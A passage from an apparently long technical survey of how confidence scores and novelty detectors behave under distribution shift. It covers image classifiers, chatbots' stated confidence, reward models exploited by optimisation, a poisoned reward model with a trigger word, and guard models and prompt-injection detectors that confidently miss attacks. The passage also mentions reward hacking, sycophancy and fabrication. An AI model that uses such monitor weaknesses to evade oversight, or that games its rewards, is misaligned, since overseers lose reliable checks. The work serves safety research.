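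The objection is weaker for ensembles of whole networks. Even plentiful familiar data only determine how a network should behave on familiar inputs, so two networks can agree on every photograph of a cat or a truck but disagree about an unfamiliar animal such as a dog. Whether they do depends on how differently training shapes them, which the single-layer experiment can't show.

Combining confidence with Mahalanobis distance improved texture detection for some models, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on nature photographs. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images, improved detection on most of the novel collections. But it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered or differently sourced pictures of the classes it knew, such as a blurred photograph of a truck.

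Li and colleagues also tried adding an "other" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but it couldn't reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Confidence still has some value despite these results, since it ranks novel inputs below familiar ones more often than not. But the results make it less likely that a better formula applied to the same classifier will catch the novel inputs that confidence misses, because the classifier never contained the information needed to identify them.

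### Images that people cannot recognise

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) took CIFAR-10 photographs that a network classified correctly and changed the pixels by increasing amounts, choosing each change so that the network kept its original answer. The pictures came to look like coloured noise. At the largest change, five volunteers recognised 8% of them, no better than guessing among ten classes, and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The network still gave the original label with almost 100% confidence.

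Borji then applied three detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary photographs. Softmax confidence flagged none of the altered images, and neither did the energy score, which combines the network's raw scores without turning them into percentages. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. The calibration error was nearly zero because the network was confident and its answers matched the original labels.

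The 0% is largely a result of the experiment's design, because the procedure searches for images that keep the network confident. The gap was much smaller on unoptimised images of house numbers, where softmax confidence flagged 53% and Mahalanobis distance flagged 70%.

Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of the images even after the smallest change, when the volunteers still recognised 88% of them, about as many as of the untouched photographs. So it was detecting the alteration, whether or not people could still recognise the image. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it caught only 43% to 50%. When Borji changed the procedure so that it also kept the network's representation of each image close to those of familiar images, detection fell from 100% to zero, while the network kept its label at least 99% of the time. The study is good evidence that high confidence doesn't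 mean an image is recognisable, but weaker evidence that Mahalanobis distance is a dependable alternative.

### What chatbots state about their confidence

Users can see a chatbot's stated confidence even when the developer hides the token probabilities, but in small models this signal is close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

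The best commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Fifty had unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model received a Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

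Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models usually stated about 25% confidence, slightly below the rate at which they guessed right. But five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly stating their chance of being right, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, scored 0.367.

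This is the clearest case of confidence working on questions whose answers a model can't have learned. But the task was easier than recognising an unfamiliar thing that looks familiar, because the colour of a kiosk is obviously unknowable from a distance, and the instructions specified that 25 meant a guess.

A model's internal activations may also contain better information about the accuracy of its answers than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' activations that tracks accuracy well and another, almost at right angles to it, that tracks stated confidence.

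### Tests with invented concepts

Invented names are useful for testing novelty because researchers can be fairly sure that no training text contained them. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) compared three ways of telling known concepts from novel ones, using 15 of each in each of eight runs. A detector separate from the language model had an AUROC of 0.966, and the model's stated confidence had one of 0.618. The third measure was the probability the model gave to answering "yes" when asked whether it knew the concept. Its AUROC was 0.292, which means the model tended to give "yes" a higher probability for novel concepts than for known ones.

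The comparison gives the external detector an advantage. A concept counted as "known" if Mouchon had taught it to the system, which stored it in a memory. The detector compared each concept with that memory, whereas the language model had to judge from what it had learned in training. Some of the concepts were real and others invented, so the model may already have known some of the "novel" ones.

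In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four families of open models and found that stated confidence was higher for fabricated answers than for accurate ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.757.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things under similar names. Mouchon's token score is the model's answer to a question about itself, so it is another form of stated confidence. Mason and Anand measured uncertainty while the model was writing the answer. Their signal beat the best scores based on the text alone by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and it reversed for citations, where models showed less uncertainty about fabricated ones than about real ones.

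Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a model that sees only the question can't always be honest. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't, in each case with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Because the question is the same in both cases, the same model would have to meet both requirements. For any ε below one half, the two probabilities would then add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. The arithmetic is right, but the proof assumes that the model is identical whether or not the study exists. In practice, a real study leaves traces in the training text, and a model can learn from them.

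How one asks a model matters a great deal. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test that asks whether something is real or fictional, starts the model's answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The average probability of "real" was 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones, close to the maximum of 1. After one kind of further training, the difference fell to 0.620. The probability of "real" was still high for real things, but it had risen to about one third for invented ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a similar measure to screen about 150 real, fictional and made-up names, and the model apparently misclassified only five.

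Users rarely ask whether something exists before asking about it. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, combined parts of real terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that did not appear in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked six widely used open models whether these things existed, the models wrongly treated them as real 16.2% of the time. When they asked what the terms meant, the rate rose to 33.4%. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3, and the more cautious models were also more likely to decline questions about real concepts. Jung and Gonen measured whether models declined to answer, not how confident they were. Their results suggest that models can explain a term without any warning even though they can often recognise it as unfamiliar when asked directly whether it exists.

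### Training a model to state its confidence

If a model states its confidence poorly, developers can train it to do better. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training rewarded the first figure for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was correct. All the training questions were maths problems with numerical answers.

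The researchers then tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table compares three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model. In each cell, the first figure is the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

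| Questions | Rewarded only for correct answers | Trained to state confidence before reasoning | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (familiar) | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.756 / 0.487 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

On the familiar maths problems, the middle version looks as well calibrated as CALIBER, but its AUROC is no better than guessing. It got 82.8% of the maths problems right, 61.4% of GPQA, 62.1% of TriviaQA and 4.9% of SimpleQA. Together with the calibration errors, these figures fit a model that states about 80% confidence whatever the question, which would explain the AUROC. That confidence is about right for the maths problems, so the model would have passed a calibration test on familiar data, but it would have stated the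 same confidence on SimpleQA, where it was wrong about 19 times out of 20.

CALIBER's confidence varies with the question, and it was well calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where the model was also right only 4.9% of the time, the calibration error of 0.399 means its average stated confidence could have been as high as 45%. That is far better than the version rewarded only for correct answers, whose stated confidence must have been close to 100%, but it would still mislead a user.

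Training can also correct a model's average confidence without improving how it ranks answers. In a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER reduced the calibration error on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.093, while the AUROC went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model's confidence on science questions was lower overall, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Corrections to token probabilities can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares raw token probabilities with confidence based on how well a model's answers agree with one another. When the language of the questions changed, agreement had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that learned to predict agreement from token probabilities did well on familiar data, but on a different set of maths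 problems its error was larger than that of the uncorrected probabilities.

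## Experiments on reward models under distribution shift

When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, the chatbot's answers drift away from those in the reward model's training data. The reward model therefore scores novel inputs in normal use.

### What a reward score measures

To learn from a pair of answers labelled with the better one, a reward model usually scores both and converts the scores into a probability:

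probability that A is better = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. The model's confidence is a softmax over the two answers' scores, so it depends only on the difference between them. If A scores 8 and B scores 3, the difference is 5 and the model is 99.3% confident in A, whether the training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. The confidences in the two answers always add up to 100%, even if both answers are nonsense.

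A single score is even less informative, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the training data, and that the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 8 can therefore be high for one prompt and low for another, and no particular value shows that an answer is unfamiliar.

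A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation of the answer. Any change to the representation that leaves this sum the same also leaves the score the same, however strange the answer becomes. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence grows far from the training data, but their proof doesn't apply directly to reward models because text can't be scaled up the way pixel values can. Still, the weighted sum has no term that shrinks for unfamiliar answers.

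### Accuracy and confidence on shifted text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an open reward model on pairs of English summaries. They then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows results averaged over the three languages.

| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
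|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points and made calibration worse. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%.

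Translating the source text made little difference. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced it with random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. The model seems to have scored the summaries largely without using the source text.

To vary the size of the shift, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words. The model was overconfident after small changes to the summaries, as it was with the translations. After very large changes, its confidence dropped sharply and it became better calibrated than on normal summaries. This is only limited reassurance, because two summaries made of random words presumably get similar scores, which puts the model's confidence near 50%, and a guess between two options is right half the time. The experiment also damaged both summaries equally, so it didn't test the danger for developers, which is one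 strange answer that outscores ordinary ones.

LeVine and colleagues also built a novelty detector from the energy score:

energy = −log(e^(score A) + e^(score B))

A higher energy means a more novel pair. The AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries, 0.63 for translated source texts and 0.77 for both together. At 95% recall, the false positive rate was between 60% and 72%.

For scores of 8 and 3, the energy is −8.007, almost exactly the negative of the higher score. The detector therefore mostly checks whether both scores are low. That helps if unfamiliar text lowers the scores, as translation apparently did. But if the model wrongly gives a strange answer a score of 15, the detector will rate that pair as more familiar than the ordinary pair.

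These results come from one reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs across several language models. An explicit reward model uses the weighted sum described above. An implicit one uses the probabilities of the language model itself:

score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

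where β is a fixed constant. In a small test, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement, which the models learned to prefer, and four that disagreed. Both designs ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had systematically reversed the preference. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model distributes probability among possible next words. Making a preferred wording more likely can make its synonyms less likely, and making a rejected wording less likely can raise the probability of its synonyms.

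They found a milder version of this pattern in realistic data. After training on general chat, explicit models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on answers the researchers had paraphrased or translated, though the explicit models also lost some accuracy. On maths and code, the implicit models did as well or better. A reward model can therefore handle a change of subject but fail on a change of wording, or the reverse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that many reward models still do worse when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes, especially models that output only a score.

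### Why optimisation finds overrated answers

In all these tests, the researchers chose the distribution shift, but when developers optimise a chatbot against a reward model, the shift results from the search for high scores.

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model is accurate on ordinary answers, but one answer in a thousand has an odd feature that lifts its score above every ordinary answer. In a test on random answers, this fault would appear in one case in a thousand. Best-of-10 would choose an answer with the odd feature 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always.

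Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal chatbot produces each answer with a probability proportional to

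original probability × e^(score/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer becomes e^(2/λ) times too common relative to answers with correct scores. With λ = 1 the factor is 7.4, and with λ = 0.25 it is about 2,981. Weakening the penalty makes the same scoring error much more damaging. The arbitrary constant in the scores does no harm here, since it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt equally.

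Random errors in a reward model's scores need not make optimised answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals an answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Optimisation then still improves answers on average, but by half as much as it raises their scores.

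Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing as answers move away from the training data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and will keep doing so past the point where extra length helps.

### How true quality falls while the score rises

Gao and colleagues measured this decline. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

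They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-1,000 has a d of about 2.4. Two formulas fitted the gold scores, measured from the original chatbot's average:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

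Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly it fades. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, the answers are no better than the original chatbot's.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues attribute the gold score's decline mainly to answers leaving the proxy's training distribution.

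"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which suggests they were harder to exploit. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

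The second extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model:

true improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the divergence from the original chatbot, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Setting p to 1 for simplicity, 600 comparisons limit the improvement to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons raise the limit only to 5.2.

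The proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any others, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model. Still, the predicted pattern fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so we can't determine the exact formula from that experiment, but it shows that collecting more comparisons brings rapidly diminishing returns.

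### Ensembles and uncertainty-aware reward models

An uncertainty-aware reward model estimates how reliable its score is. Developers can build one from an ensemble of reward models, hoping the members will give similar scores to familiar answers and divergent scores to unfamiliar ones.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies them to two invented answers.

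| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 8, 7, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Y | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean favours X, while the other two methods favour Y because the models disagree about X.

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold model, but in some experiments they also reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, they saw no decline in the gold score, even when choosing from 12,500 answers. Using the mean score led to a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty on divergence. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

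Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences and factual-consistency labels. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models made from different language models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

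This diversity made ensembles more useful. In one summarisation test, an ensemble built from different language models chose summaries that beat the original chatbot's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single language model and 85.3% for an average individual reward model.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After optimisation against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained them. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The ensembles gave no useful warning because all their members rewarded the lists and the longer summaries.

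Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well when two answers are close in quality, but not when the input is far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and compares the outputs.

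The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. If a gold model also overrates lists, a chatbot that writes too many of them will appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own work, where scores from a language model not trained on the preference data showed more decline than scores from a large reward model that was trained on it.

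Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, optimising a chatbot against the ensemble's mean approaches the result of optimising it against the average reward model. If that average is correct, the ensemble removes the problem, but any error the models share remains. Suppose five models all overrate lists by 2 points and also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45 but leaves the 2-point error unchanged. The variance penalty doesn't correct the shared error either, because that error doesn't make the models' scores differ.

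Ensembles that use less compute may make shared errors more likely. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three scoring heads, which reduced the decline compared with an ordinary reward model. But the heads share most of their network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a pretrained model already limits useful disagreement.

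### Warnings in the reward model's activations

A reward model's activations can contain signs of trouble that its score does not show. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly and changed them until the ranking reversed, while trying to keep the meaning the same. They paraphrased the words that most affected the score, or added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. For one model with deliberately corrupted training data, they inserted a trigger word into the prompt. They then tested whether a small classifier could distinguish changed pairs from unchanged ones. The table gives its AUROC on a set of safety-related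 conversations.

| Reward model | Change | Ordinary activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 0.554 | 0.988 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Added sentences | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Paraphrase | 0.538 | 0.985 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Trigger word | 0.611 | 0.982 |

The sparse features are computed from the same network's activations, so those activations already contained the information. This differs from the feature collapse that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, whose representations of cats and dogs were nearly identical.

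But the researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of change, on labelled examples of that change. The high figures therefore show that sparse features can reveal a known problem. The advantage also held for new variants of the changes. This is encouraging, but detecting a new variant is easier than detecting a failure of an unknown kind.

Detecting a reversed ranking was also easier than correcting it. For the Llama model, a learned correction restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. A system could still send the pairs it detects as reversed to a person for review.

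### What optimisation adds to the failure

Part of the failure is the same as in classifiers. The confidence formula compares the available options without measuring how familiar they are, and confidence can stay high when accuracy drops. This alone may do only moderate damage, since the model LeVine and colleagues tested still ranked almost two thirds of the translated pairs correctly.

Optimisation makes rare errors common and produces answers with unusually high scores. A detector that flags low scores caught some translated inputs, because translation seems to have lowered their scores, but it would be especially likely to accept optimised answers. Confidence fails in the same way, because an overrated answer outscores an ordinary one by a wide margin, and a wide margin means high confidence.

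Optimisation can also undermine a novelty signal that developers include in the reward. If they subtract a penalty when reward models disagree, the chatbot can still raise its reward through errors that all the models share. Training does not directly optimise against a signal that developers only monitor. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank a chatbot's summaries as its training progressed, especially when the reward models came from different language models. A developer could treat falling agreement as a reason to stop and collect new human judgements, but would still miss a habit that every reward model rewards.

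## Experiments on safety classifiers under distribution shift

Developers who optimise a chatbot against a reward model cause the distribution shift themselves. A safety classifier usually only monitors, so its data change for other reasons. Users may write in ways that the training examples didn't include, or a chatbot may cause a kind of harm that the labels never covered. Some classifiers also read another model's internal activations, which change when developers update that model. *UniGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes unseen content from unseen policies, where a policy is the set of rules that defines what counts as unsafe.

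### New inputs

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. These guards are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the paper measured their confidence by rescaling the probabilities of those words to add up to 100%. Several guards, including Meta's Llama Guard and the open model WildGuard, had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, but the error ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%.

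WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9% on prompts disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct. At this F1, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the calibration error. At least 21 points must therefore come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. WildGuard's main calibration problem on these prompts was underconfidence, which wastes reviewers' time but is less dangerous than overconfidence.

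High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration, because a classifier's verdict depends only on which label has the higher raw score, while its confidence depends on how much higher it is. If "unsafe" leads by 2, the confidence is 88%, and a lead of 6 raises it to 99.8% without changing the verdict. Llama Guard was better at finding unsafe responses written by the chatbot Starling (F1 66.7%) than by Llama 2 (44.4%), yet its calibration error was 46.3% for Starling and 10.5% for Llama 2. The error was probably lower for Llama 2 because that model complied so rarely that a confident "safe" was nearly always right.

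Dividing the raw scores by a constant can reduce overconfidence without changing any verdict. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one dataset, where it cut Llama Guard's calibration error from 20.5% to 9.4%. On another dataset, the same constant reduced the error only from 68.1% to 66.7%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that guard models' scores also vary between paraphrases, especially in smaller models.

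Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that works differently. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. The raw score is

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and a sigmoid converts it into a probability. The researchers compared LLaDA-Guard with existing guards on datasets it had not trained on. In the table, log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave the correct label. It punishes confident errors heavily, since a wrong verdict costs 0.9 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The last column uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

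| Guard model | F1 | Calibration error | Log loss | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.33 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.48 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.47 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 12.7% | 1.69 | 93.2% |

Lek and colleagues also counted the wrong verdicts that each guard gave with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard's rate of these errors was low and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher, even though Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. The count is useful because a guard with a relatively low calibration error can still make very confident errors. Llama Guard 4 had a lower calibration error than Qwen3Guard but more than three times the log loss, so some of its errors must have been extremely confident.

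It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from the new method. When the researchers asked the same network for a direct verdict, its average F1 over five datasets was about four percentage points lower, but they had trained it to restore words, which put the direct verdict at a disadvantage. They also ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which may have inflated its false alarms. LLaDA-Guard's score still only compares two labels, so a bizarre text with a log-likelihood of −900 under "unsafe" and −904 under "safe" gets a 98% probability of being unsafe, although it fits neither.

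Shortcuts could explain many confident errors. When Lek and colleagues showed guards a prompt a tenth at a time, ordinary guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty at a fragment such as "credit card details". They also attached the same harmless response to a harmless prompt and then to a harmful one, and asked the guards to judge the response. Qwen3Guard called the response "unsafe" 42 percentage points more often with the harmful prompt, WildGuard 31 points more often and LLaDA-Guard 6 points more often. The rate did not change for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses.

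Long inputs can also make safety classifiers perform worse. In one experiment, a harmful phrase appeared at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt, surrounded by more and more harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1, while several ordinary guards got much worse when the phrase came early in a long text.

### Why an average can hide confident misses

A safety classifier sees far more harmless inputs than harmful ones, so an average over all inputs mostly reflects the harmless ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined this problem in three detectors of prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document to redirect the model that reads it. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of familiar harmless prompts would exceed it, then kept that threshold on other datasets.

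The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of injections. Their average confidence that a missed injection was harmless was always between 99% and 100%. A very low threshold would partly guarantee this, because a detector would then miss only inputs it rated as very unlikely to be attacks. But Biswas also measured calibration error, which does not depend on the threshold. On one dataset, a detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 on the injections alone.

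The detector's calibration error of 0.907 on injections is compatible with its much lower overall error because the dataset contained only 60 injections and 778 harmless documents. Injections made up 7.2% of the inputs, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065, so the errors on injections can account for the whole overall figure. With 77,800 harmless documents, those errors would have added only about 0.0007. A developer who checks calibration on ordinary traffic would therefore see a nearly perfect score from a detector that confidently accepts most injections.

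### New kinds of harm

A classifier that has learned to detect certain signs of harm may treat their absence as evidence of safety. When Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt consisting of a single space, WildGuard rated it 99.5% likely to be safe. That score is reasonable for a blank prompt, but a new kind of harm with none of the learned signs could get the same score. One version of Aegis-Guard, by contrast, rated the space only 29.4% likely to be safe.

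*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of confidence across kinds of harm. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. The researchers tested it on ten kinds of chatbot failure, using 44 existing benchmarks and no labelled examples. They put a short description of each kind of failure into a standard question, such as whether a response shows sycophancy, meaning that it defers to the user's opinion.

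Jev's confidence in a verdict was measured as the distance of its probability from 50%. The AUROC for how well this confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.780 overall, 0.878 for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 0.846 for disguised harmful requests and 0.807 for deception. It was only 0.575 for concealed uncertainty. For social bias it was 0.355, so confidence tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The most confident tenth of the social-bias verdicts were all wrong, whereas across all ten kinds of failure, 99.4% of the most confident tenth were right.

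Guo and colleagues attribute the social-bias result to a mismatch between the question and the label. Jev was asked whether the chatbot was misbehaving, but the label recorded whether two texts about people of different genders or races differed in certain ways. About 90% of the pairs had a positive label, while Jev's average probability was 35%. Suppose three pairs are all labelled positive and Jev gives them probabilities of 5%, 35% and 60%. Its most confident answer, the "no" at 5%, is wrong, and its least confident, the "yes" at 60%, is right. Confidence then ranks the answers backwards, even if Jev's probabilities rank the texts sensibly.

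The labels are partly at fault. The prompt in one benchmark instructed the chatbot to make clear which of two people was more competent, which practically forced the difference that was then labelled as bias. Jev's answer that this was not misbehaviour may have been reasonable. The concealed-uncertainty labels are also unreliable. On one of those benchmarks, two language models applied the same official instructions and agreed barely more often than chance. The figure of 0.355 is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between Jev's answers and the labels than of how often Jev misses real bias.

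A sycophancy benchmark shows more directly how much the definition of failure matters. Its official label records whether the chatbot's answer is wrong, regardless of whether the user influenced it. When the researchers showed Jev the correct answer, its AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.540 to 0.941. When they relabelled the cases by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same information lowered the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288, because Jev had started to grade whether the answer was correct instead of whether the chatbot had deferred to the user.

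A classifier's confidence can therefore be informative about the question it answers but misleading about the harm an overseer cares about. Developers can improve the question only if someone has thought of the harm. Even then, questions tailored to each benchmark left the overall AUROC of Jev's confidence almost unchanged at 0.779.

Average calibration can also hide large errors on individual benchmarks. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 across all benchmarks combined, but the median error within a single benchmark was 0.168, and chance alone would produce only 0.074 in samples of that size. If a detector gives every text a 50% probability, and the true rates are 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another equally large one, it is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 30 points on each. Guo and colleagues found that choosing a new threshold from ten labelled examples raised the median F1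 from 0.706 to 0.793. This takes little labelling, but someone must already have recognised the new harm.

### Changes in the model that a classifier reads

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Probes require little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. But a probe learns what one particular model's activations mean, and updating the model can change those meanings even if users and harms stay the same.

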